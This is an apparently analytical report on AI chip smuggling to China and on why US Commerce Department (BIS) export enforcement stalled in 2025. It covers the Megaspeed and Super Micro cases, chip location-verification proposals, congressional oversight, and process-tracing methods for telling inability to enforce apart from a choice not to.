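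CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives two reasons to expect smuggling. China has a long history of getting around US export controls, and American chips are faster, more plentiful and better supported by software than the chips Chinese companies can buy legally. But CNAS adds that past smuggling rarely led to penalties, so that history may partly reflect weak enforcement.

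### Inspections abroad

US agents need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad, even when the EAR cover the goods there. Nazak Nikakhtar told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" end-use checks when she was in government, sometimes allowing only half a day for a check.

In October 2022 BIS began to penalize Chinese companies for this. Under the policy, described in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS puts a company on the Unverified List if it can't complete a check within 60 days of asking. If the host government is still blocking the check 60 days later, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because their government had prevented timely checks, and took 27 other parties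 off the Unverified List, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022).

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably helped, but the timing suggests that the pressure worked too. It works on companies that want to keep buying American goods, but a front company that plans to close after one order has much less to lose.

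Enforcing the controls on chips that pass through Southeast Asia depends on other governments. Malaysia lacked a legal framework for enforcing US chip controls, though it could act on American tip-offs, according to *What KL Can Do to Align With Chip Export Curbs* (Teoh, 2025). In July 2025 it began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance US AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes the region's leaders as walking a "geopolitical tightrope". The Bureau of Industry and Security says new trade agreements with several countries require them to coordinate on export enforcement.

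Punishment is subject to the same limits. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but arresting someone abroad requires an indictment and then extradition.

### Resellers and front companies

Nvidia sells some chips directly to data centers. Others go through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that following the full paper trail of every chip isn't feasible, because investigators would need company records from several countries.

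The chips also take up little space for their value. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025. They would fill 35,000 eight-chip servers, or an average of fewer than 100 a day across all routes.

A buyer can conceal Chinese ownership by forming a new company. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* describes Nettrix as a company that Sugon, a Chinese firm under US restrictions, formed to acquire Nvidia chips. BIS can restrict such a company once it finds out, but by then the company may already have the chips.

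Megaspeed is the most disputed example. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly incorporated Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang. Three weeks earlier, BIS had tightened its rules on companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

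If the report is right, Megaspeed's ownership may have been hard to trace, but the warning signs were not hard to spot. A licensing officer would probably have asked how a company with no customers and $5.7 million planned to pay for billions of dollars of hardware. But Megaspeed didn't need a license, because on paper it was a Singaporean company.

### Relying on sellers

Without a license review, the seller is the main check. Nvidia is not liable for what happens after a distributor resells its chips unless Nvidia had "knowledge", in the broad legal sense, that the distributor meant to divert them. BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. But the original seller is likely to know less about a chip's user each time the chip changes hands.

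Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he had not known at the time of any diversion by Megaspeed, and that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the hearings pointed at least to "a massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia. He also notes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, while other Nvidia customers went on supplying it. Nvidia's list did not bind those customers, as a BIS listing would have.

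### Renting chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Estevez thought this gap was riskier than smuggling, which he considered unlikely to supply the volume China needed. Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power suggests he underestimated smuggling, though he may be right that renting matters more.

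Rental limits are also harder to check than sales. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that officials have to manage how companies accumulate and use computing power over time, where before they blocked individual shipments. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate each customer's use from their own records and report it to BIS or accredited auditors:

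*Computing used = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed reached × seconds of use*

For example, 800 H200 chips running at half their peak speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a customer split the job evenly among ten providers, each would record only a tenth of that. To see the whole job, providers would have to share information, as banks do about suspected fraud.

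### Checking where a chip is

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the government and companies could put in place within about a year. Their ratings are based on their own judgment, not tests. The table combines some of their ten methods.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Costly, and owners can stage equipment |
| Random requests to send chips in | High | Needs a registry of owners and trained staff abroad |
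| Measuring a chip's response time | High | Can't locate chips before installation |
| Video inspection | Medium | Owners can fake the video |
| Stricter customer checks, with audits | Medium | Depends on incomplete ownership data |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Customers can split their use |
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | A front company can invent a plausible business |

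The response-time method costs little. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometers of it, a range that includes data centers in southern Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

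An operator can slow a chip's reply to hide its location, but a strict time limit would count a slow reply as a failure. Fast private cables can make a distant chip seem closer if the checkers assume ordinary internet speeds. Anyone who takes over a landmark server can also falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is roughly the price of 400 smuggled chips. A chip diverted on the way to the data center never replies, so BIS would also need to know when each chip should have come online.

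Random requests would close some of that gap. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner had diverted half its chips, a request for five would have about a 97% chance of including a missing one. If it had diverted only a tenth, BIS would need to request about 30 for the same chance to reach 96%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centers already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study. At that rate an 800-chip center replaces about four a year, so a request for 30 would be a burden. The method is better for detecting large-scale diversion than small thefts.

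Even an in-person inspection can fail to detect that servers have been diverted. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a law firm during an inspection. Liaw, the company's co-founder, has denied the charges. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the servers run.

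In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that tracking would create a security weakness and burden honest companies more than smugglers. He also argues that a chip's location reveals little about its use, since a chip in Singapore could serve an American company or one with ties to China. That is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but an unlicensed chip found in Shenzhen would still be strong evidence of a violation.

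### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location verification for advanced chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported that the original text gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on these chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

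A measure before Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defense bill, and the administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to keep the measure in the final version. It is not yet law, although Congress has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century.

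The chip industry's trade association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) quotes the phrase in arguing against the bill. The article's author voted in Congress in 1998 for tighter controls on satellites, and says those controls led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. Customers might avoid American chips for similar reasons.

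The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use software that can track the location of their processors for US government audits. The policy doesn't cover smugglers who buy from resellers and never install the software.

### Better data and intelligence

BIS knows much more about what leaves the United States than about what happens to it afterwards. Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in an interview covered by Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* that BIS didn't get good information on actual exports under its licenses until George W. Bush's second term. He thinks the next big improvement would be to know what leaves third countries and where it goes. Some of that information is already available in Chinese government records,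 Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, which C4ADS used to trace smuggling routes.

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes collecting better data from the first sale onward. The government would certify distributors, require them to use preapproved shipping companies that report to BIS, and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. This would help most with honest resellers, since a certified distributor's customer could still resell the chips privately.

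Intelligence agencies can see things that BIS can't, including suspicious payments and who is behind shell companies. Estevez said BIS officers already have the agencies' full support. Chung (2025), a former intelligence officer, describes that support in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* as one-off reports by email and temporary teams on particular cases. He proposes placing about ten specialists from the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies inside BIS, which he says would need no new law or budget. Companies might then share less with BIS for fear that spy agencies would see their trade secrets, so he would keep their compliance reports separate. He blames the lack of routine cooperation more on policy trade-offs within the government, including Commerce's dual job of promoting and restricting exports, than on technical limits.

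### What difficulty leaves unexplained

These obstacles explain undetected smuggling well, but not why BIS sometimes failed to act on what it had found. In its audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that BIS didn't always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable end-use check. In the China audit, the auditors had to point out the 13 checks whose parties BIS had left off its watch list before BIS followed up on them. A BIS supervisor partly blamed software that can't alert anyone to an overdue check, which is a problem of resources and management. BIS didn't need a foreign government's agreement to take any of these steps.

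Officials also made some rules harder to enforce than they needed to be. Under the headquarters rule, someone has to discover who really owns a buyer in Singapore. Large orders to Singapore have generally needed a license since November 2026, so the seller only has to know where an order is going, and BIS can ask about the owner before the chips ship.

Some of the remaining gaps come from US rules rather than smugglers' skill. According to McGuire, companies can still sell AI chips without a license to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The *New York Times* has reported that Aivres was a primary supplier to Megaspeed. Closing this gap might take an act of Congress, because a domestic sale is not an export. But Aivres operates in the United States, so American agents can demand its records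 without asking another government.

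## What each explanation predicts, and which records could test it

A smuggling investigation that BIS opened but never finished fits all four explanations. The agents may have had no time for it, a political appointee may have stopped it, a memo about it may have gone unanswered, or the evidence may have been in a Malaysian warehouse that no American could enter. Political scientists faced the same problem when studying squatters in Colombia and tax evaders in Germany, and developed ways to tell whether a government can't enforce a law or chooses not to.

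### Unable or unwilling

Much of this work builds on Alisha Holland's theory of forbearance. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland 2015) defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". Holland asks three questions in order. The first is whether the government has the means to punish the violation. If it doesn't, enforcement is simply weak. The second is whether an official with power over enforcement wants the violation to go unpunished. If no such official does, a capable government will enforce the law. The third is whether the government can change its mind later. If it can't, it has in effect legalized the conduct.

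By this definition, the May 2025 non-enforcement notice was probably forbearance, since BIS announced the choice and could have reversed it at any time until it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Whether dropping a smuggling case counts as forbearance depends on what officials wanted, which they now dispute.

Holland mostly studied leniency that politicians advertise. In her survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Few voters want the government to be lenient with chip smugglers, so an official who was lenient would have good reason to keep quiet about it and write little down.

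Holland also argues that enforcement is uniformly weak when an agency lacks staff or money. If that happened at BIS, chip cases should have fared about as badly as firearms cases of similar size and difficulty. The test is imperfect because an overloaded agency sets priorities, so its results will be uneven even if it isn't protecting anyone.

A government can also deliberately keep an agency short of resources. *Governing through non-enforcement* (Dewey and Di Carlo) argues that some German states did this to their tax offices. The states collect taxes but must share most of the proceeds, so an extra €100 of wage tax in Schleswig-Holstein leaves the state with about €9. Light enforcement also attracts businesses. In 2011 Bavaria had 1,791 tax auditors, while the official staffing formula called for 2,200. The shortfall had been 240 in 2006. The paper infers that the shortage was deliberate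 because the state was otherwise capable, its leaders knew how much revenue more auditors would bring in, and public auditors had warned about the shortage for years.

Some of this applies to BIS, whose shortages were also well known. But a government trying to weaken the agency would probably not have asked Congress for the largest budget increase in the agency's history, as the Trump administration did. The comparison with Germany also fails in practice, because without an up-to-date workforce plan, nobody can measure the gap between the staff BIS has and the staff it needs.

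Dewey and Di Carlo describe two other techniques. Politicians can write rules with loopholes or weak penalties, or put off fixing a rule they know is failing. Both are relevant to the chip controls, since Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. Whether anyone left that gap open on purpose is a separate question from whether BIS dropped cases.

In *Enforcement Process Tracing*, Bozçağa and Holland (2018) investigate why enforcement failed by following decisions from one office to the next and comparing the results with the statistical pattern they would expect if politicians had not intervened. They applied this method to action against squatters in Colombia and to building permits in Turkey. For BIS, it would mean recording where each lead about advanced AI chips stopped, and doing the same for leads about other goods.

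### Evidence that rules out and evidence that nearly proves

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence into categories that build on Stephen Van Evera's work. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out, but passing one proves little. For example, a suspect must have been in the city where the crime took place, but being there doesn't prove guilt. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, though the explanation can survive without it.

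The claim that Kessler deliberately stopped a particular case would be false if records showed that he had never heard of it. Records showing that he knew about the case would only make him one of the people who might have stopped it. A dated message from him telling agents to drop the case because of trade talks would be very strong evidence that he did. Its absence would weaken the claim only slightly, since he could have given the order by phone.

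Similar tests apply to the other explanations. If agents finished a case and recommended a penalty, a shortage of agents can't explain why it stopped there. A closing memo that blamed the caseload would be strong evidence of a shortage if it was written before the controversy began. If an officer had already photographed the empty racks, the difficulty of inspecting foreign sites can't explain what BIS did next. A letter from a foreign government refusing an inspection would be strong evidence for that explanation. Mismanagement is the hardest explanation to rule out because it could cause almost any delay, so its supporters should have to show the same mismanagement in files where nobody stood to gain from delay.

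Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. His running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which one suspect is timid and the victim died from a savage blow. Whether timidity clears the suspect or only makes his guilt less likely depends on what the investigator believes about timid people. Similarly, a phone call between an Nvidia lawyer and Kessler looks damning to someone who thinks such calls are rare, but ordinary to someone who knows that exporters call BIS all the time.

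### What each explanation predicts

| | Too little money and staff | Policy choice | Bad management | Hard for any agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Long-standing; worse as work grows | Changes with trade talks or company lobbying | Worse after leaders change or experts leave | Similar under every administration |
| Who escapes | Targets of slow, complicated cases | Chinese buyers, or one company's customers | No clear pattern | Whoever hides best |
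| Where cases stop | Before an agent starts, or midway | After agents recommend action | Wherever a signature is needed | Before detection, or at a foreign site |
| Effect of new money | Backlog falls once agents are trained | More cases reach the same block | Little, and posts stay empty | Small |
| Speed of reversal | A year or more | Days or weeks | Months, under new managers | Slow without new technology or foreign help |
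| Paper trail | Requests for staff; files closed for lack of time | Instructions, or advice rejected without reasons | Unanswered memos and contradictory orders | Refused inspections and false documents |

The timing of a drop in enforcement in 2025 does little to show whether policy or mismanagement caused it. Within a few months early that year, BIS got new leaders, lost many of its experts and had to work around trade talks with China, while Nvidia lobbied hard to sell there. Such a drop fits a simple shortage of agents less well, and it is evidence against the idea that only the smugglers' skill had changed.

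The speed of the reversal is a better test of the explanations. CBS News reported that Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, under pressure from Congress, after a long stretch without additions to the Entity List. The *New York Times* had published its story about Alice Huang on October 29, so the listing followed within about a month. BIS didn't have time to hire and train anyone, which makes a staff shortage an unlikely reason for the earlier delay. A shortage is still possible, since BIS may have moved staff from other cases, and Holland notes that governments that struggle with routine work can manage an occasional crackdown.

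The most useful test is probably to find the step at which cases stop, because each office leaves its own record. But agents who expect a refusal from higher up may stop recommending action. The files would then show cases ending with the agents, as if the agents lacked time. Investigators would need to interview the agents as well as count the files.

New money has told us little so far, because agents hired with the fiscal 2026 increase have barely had time to finish a case.

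### A worked example with invented numbers

A single piece of evidence rarely settles which explanation is right, so it helps to ask how much it should change our beliefs. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) treats probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief given limited information. Those beliefs then change according to how well each explanation predicted what investigators found.

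Suppose auditors review one chip case and find that agents finished their work and recommended a penalty, but nothing happened for the next year. The numbers below are illustrative, and the example assumes that one of the four explanations is the main cause.

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of this finding if true | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little money and staff | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 12% |
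| Policy choice | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 48% |
| Bad management | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 36% |
| Hard for any agency | 20% | 5% | 0.01 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives the last column. The probability of policy choice more than doubles but stays slightly below one half, because badly run agencies also lose finished files.

Suppose the auditors find that firearms cases stopped at the same desk just as often. We would not expect that from a bargain with Beijing or a favor to Nvidia. If the chances of this finding under each explanation are 40%, 10%, 60% and 20%, in the same order, the probability of policy choice falls to 15% and that of bad management rises to about 68%. Investigators who looked only at chip cases could therefore easily reach the wrong answer.

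The same arithmetic gives a misleading result when a source is counted twice. If the original finding came from one unnamed official, and a reader treats a second news story quoting the same person as new evidence, the probability of policy choice rises from 48% to 70%. Much of the public information about BIS in 2025 comes from unnamed people, and news outlets may well have spoken to some of the same ones.

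Sworn denials are also weak evidence, because officials would probably deny blocking cases whether or not they had done so. Dates and names are stronger evidence because investigators can check them against the files.

Real cases can have more than one cause. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to later work showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. For example, a case that needs three years of work, waits 18 months for an agent and then waits another year for a decision from Kessler would take five and a half years and miss the five-year limit. BIS would have met the limit if either delay had been avoided, so neither is the only real cause.

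### Whose policy?

The claim that weak enforcement is a policy choice can't be tested until we specify who made the choice. Congress sets the budget and the time limits, and it has not required BIS to pursue any particular kind of smuggling case. The president decides what to trade with Beijing. The commerce secretary and the under secretary who runs BIS can each hold up a case or a listing.

What counts as evidence depends on whether a theory attributes lenient enforcement to the president or to the commerce secretary. Unnamed sources told Axios that Lutnick resisted action Trump had approved, a claim Commerce partly denied. A record of Trump's approval would count against the theory of a national bargain and support the theory that the secretary was responsible.

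BIS is also easier to control than the German tax offices. Dewey and Di Carlo argue that German politicians had to weaken enforcement indirectly, because the law protects tax officials from orders about individual cases. Kessler and Lutnick face no such barrier, so either could spare a company by not signing a recommendation.

### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | Who can demand it |
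|---|---|---|
| Chip leads and cases, with dates and reasons for closing | BIS | Congress, GAO, inspector general |
| End-use checks, including canceled ones | BIS | Congress, GAO, inspector general |
| Proposals and votes on Entity List additions | Commerce, State, Defense, Energy | Congress, GAO, each department's inspector general |
| Messages between Nvidia and officials | Commerce and Nvidia | Congress, prosecutors |
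| Accounts of White House meetings | White House | Congress, if the president doesn't claim privilege |

The Entity List records may be the easiest to obtain, because four departments have copies and Commerce can't lose or withhold all of them.

The public can see very little of this evidence. Section 1761 of the Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to keep license applications and enforcement information confidential, even when someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The rule protects companies' trade secrets, but it also lets Secretary Lutnick release or withhold evidence about his own department.

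Congress can get around this because Commerce must give a committee with jurisdiction "any information obtained at any time" under the EAR if its chairman or senior minority member asks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power on July 23, 2026, without needing a vote or a subpoena. According to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she demanded that Kessler turn over documents on loopholes created when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. One loophole concerned chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC, which had made chips that Huawei ordered through a front company. A January 2025 rule required factories to check such customers, but it depended on the worldwide license requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing. According to McGuire, the November 2026 rule restored the restrictions.

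Warren's power covers only information that BIS "obtained". That plainly includes what companies file and what agents collect, but the department could argue that an instruction from Kessler to his own staff is something BIS created, and so falls outside the act. The act also sets no penalty for refusing to comply. A committee that receives confidential company data can't publish it unless the full committee finds that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national interest.

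In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on approved chip sales to Chinese companies. RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on Nvidia After Subpoena Threat* (2026) says the sales came from 21 license applications. That is an average of about 42,000 chips per application. The figures help show what the licensing policy was, but not why smuggling investigations stalled.

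Representative Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, has requested more useful records. RedState reports that he wrote to Kessler for the results of all end-use checks "conducted, attempted, or initiated" in Asia that involved AI chips or servers, including any that Commerce canceled. He also asked for all licenses and applications involving Megaspeed or its affiliates. Records of canceled checks are valuable because they document decisions not to inspect, which otherwise leave little trace.

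Mast's list would need a baseline. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that officers never carried out 23 of 642 checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, or about 3.6%. If the list showed a hypothetical 10 cancellations in 100 checks on AI chips, the chance of a result that high at a 3.6% rate would be less than 1%. Even so, the difference could come from the countries rather than the chips, because checks in Malaysia and Singapore depend on different governments. Records for other goods in the same countries would be a better comparison, but Mast didn't ask for them.

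The Senate has concentrated on testimony. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, cited the Export Control Reform Act and Senate rules as the basis for his inquiry in a November letter to Jensen Huang, according to The Tribune's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen’s testimony* (2026). Republican senators said on December 1 that Lutnick had refused to attend a hearing planned for December 10. Semafor reported that the White House had told him not to appear, which the White House denied. He then agreed to a closed session and later to a public one on December 17.

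On December 3 the committee approved a motion by Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, that authorizes Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he doesn't show up. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony* reports that it passed by voice vote. Scott has not needed to issue the subpoena. A subpoena would be difficult to enforce because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone for contempt of Congress. The law that lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in civil court also doesn't cover officials who refuse in their official capacity. Scott also asked Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, according to RadarOnline. This request could matter more than the hearing, since a later inquiry can use any records that survive.

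There will probably be later inquiries, because Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the committees from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised oversight of Nvidia and chips. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas on matters where they can now only send letters, including whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the firm run by Lutnick's sons, affected his decisions. No one has established any wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*.

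The inspector general is better placed than a committee to go through hundreds of files. The office's earlier audit of checks in China found open cases that BIS managers hadn't known about. The office can examine Commerce's records and subpoena documents from companies, but it generally can't force former employees to testify, and the president can remove the inspector general. GAO can compare BIS with other agencies, and the Export Control Reform Act doesn't allow Commerce to withhold export information from GAO. In practice, though, GAO often depends on cooperation, and BIS never gave it the staffing model it asked about.

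Criminal trials could reveal unpublished documents. Prosecutors must give defendants any important evidence in their favor, and in a smuggling trial that might include notes showing that officials knew about a shipment and let it proceed. A joint statement by Commerce and Justice on Megaspeed said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Those charges show that the administration did not tolerate all smuggling. Trials may not show whether it spared particular companies, because a jury decides whether the defendant broke the law, not why BIS was slow. Many defendants also plead guilty before any evidence comes out, and grand jury material usually stays secret.

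### What each diagnosis would require

If BIS lacks money and staff, the remedy is a larger appropriation, like the one the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Congress could also require a workforce plan, so it would know what the money was supposed to achieve.

If the problem is policy, money won't fix it, and Congress would have to reduce the officials' discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would do this for licenses. As introduced, it would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution in that time. According to McGuire, the act would also write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved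 the act 42–2 in January 2026, and Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that the final defense bill will include it with few changes.

Congress's power to block a license may be weak in practice. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) notes that the process follows the one for major foreign arms sales, which Congress has never used to stop a sale. The fixed ban on Blackwell sales would be stronger, since Congress would not have to act again.

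The dispute over the bill is partly about whether the president or Congress should control chip export policy. The activist Laura Loomer objected that the bill takes control away from Trump and gives Congress a veto. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post making a similar complaint. Mast called the criticism Nvidia's "lobbying talking points". Opponents also make an economic case. Townhall argues that American restrictions helped Huawei grow, noting that the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But China was also pushing its companies to use domestic chips, so it is unclear how much of that growth a looser American policy would have prevented.

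The AI Overwatch Act would do little about investigations that officials drop, because smugglers don't apply for licenses. To address those, Congress would need to impose other duties on BIS, such as a deadline for deciding on each serious lead and a confidential report to committees on every chip case it closes. Congress would probably also have to say who could sue if BIS ignored these duties, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual provisions for court review. The report is more practical than the deadline because it would leave officials free to drop weak cases and would create the record that is missing now.

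If BIS is badly run, the president could replace its leaders, fill the vacant senior posts and let managers below the under secretary decide routine matters. This would be cheap and fairly quick, although the Senate must confirm a new under secretary. It would fail if Kessler's instructions came from Lutnick or the White House, because his successor would get the same ones. If the main problem is that smuggling is hard to detect, location checks on chips, as in the Chip Security Act, and agreements with governments in Southeast Asia would help more.

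The wrong remedy could make things worse. New agents would send more recommendations to an office that already leaves them unanswered, and an understaffed agency would miss new deadlines as it already misses the 90-day limit on license reviews. Funding the fiscal 2027 request would help test whether a shortage of agents is the cause, because it would reduce caseloads. If finished chip cases still stalled, the shortage could no longer be the reason.

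## Why investigations of chip smuggling stalled in 2025

On December 3, 2026, CBS News reported that dozens of BIS investigations into Nvidia chips had come almost to a halt in 2025, citing four unnamed sources familiar with the enforcement division's work. They said that Lutnick and Kessler regularly kept agents from examining foreign companies suspected of selling chips to China. One source counted "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, and said they were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang and the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter. A Commerce official said that cases on some high-volume exporters "just went away". The sources said frustrated investigators then began taking their leads to the FBI.

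A spokesman for Lutnick said any allegation that Lutnick interfered in cases was "completely false". Other Commerce officials and Nvidia had not responded when CBS published the story.

The sources probably know whether cases stopped, since people in a division of about 300 hear about one another's work. They are less likely to know why, and even if cases stopped after meetings with Nvidia, the meetings may not have been the reason. The figure of 50 or 60 comes from one person, and CBS named only two companies, Megaspeed and Super Micro, so outsiders can't check the rest. All four sources feared retribution, which is a good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity keeps readers from judging whether any of them had a grievance or had already spoken to other reporters. One source's claim that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day would be easy to check against phone records.

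### The prosecutions

The administration points to its prosecutions. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, which Hindustan Times reported before the CBS story, there were 17 defendants in six investigations. Six publicly announced cases also total 17 defendants, if a Texas company that pleaded guilty is included.

| Case | Charges announced | Defendants | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
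| California, ALX Solutions | August 2025 | 2 | Exports from October 2022 to July 2025 |
| Florida, Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 4 | 400 chips exported, two more shipments stopped |
| Texas, Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | 4 | At least $160 million of chips |
| New York, Super Micro | March 2026 | 3 | Buyer ordered $2.5 billion of servers |
| Georgia | March 2026 | 3 | $170 million order, never completed |
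| California, Earthmade Computer | October 2026 | 1 | More than $300 million of servers |

Prosecutors in Florida allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any real estate, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group exported 400 older A100 chips, and law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

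In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors also charged two other men, though the department stressed that those charges were only allegations. It announced the case on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, according to Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. Prosecutors were evidently still free to pursue people who sold H200s without a license.

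In the Georgia case, the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring* describes an order for 750 servers, placed in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. The seller noticed that one of the people involved had a company based in China, the chipmaker couldn't verify the user in Thailand, and the deal fell through before any chips changed hands.

These six cases are good evidence that the administration did not tolerate all chip smuggling. But BIS may still have dropped dozens of other investigations, and CBS's sources say that some cases, including the largest of the six, continued only because investigators took them elsewhere.

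### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert Super Micro's servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which sent them to China in unmarked boxes. False documents led Super Micro to believe the buyer would keep the servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to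 sending AI chips to China*, the buyer was based in Thailand and the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

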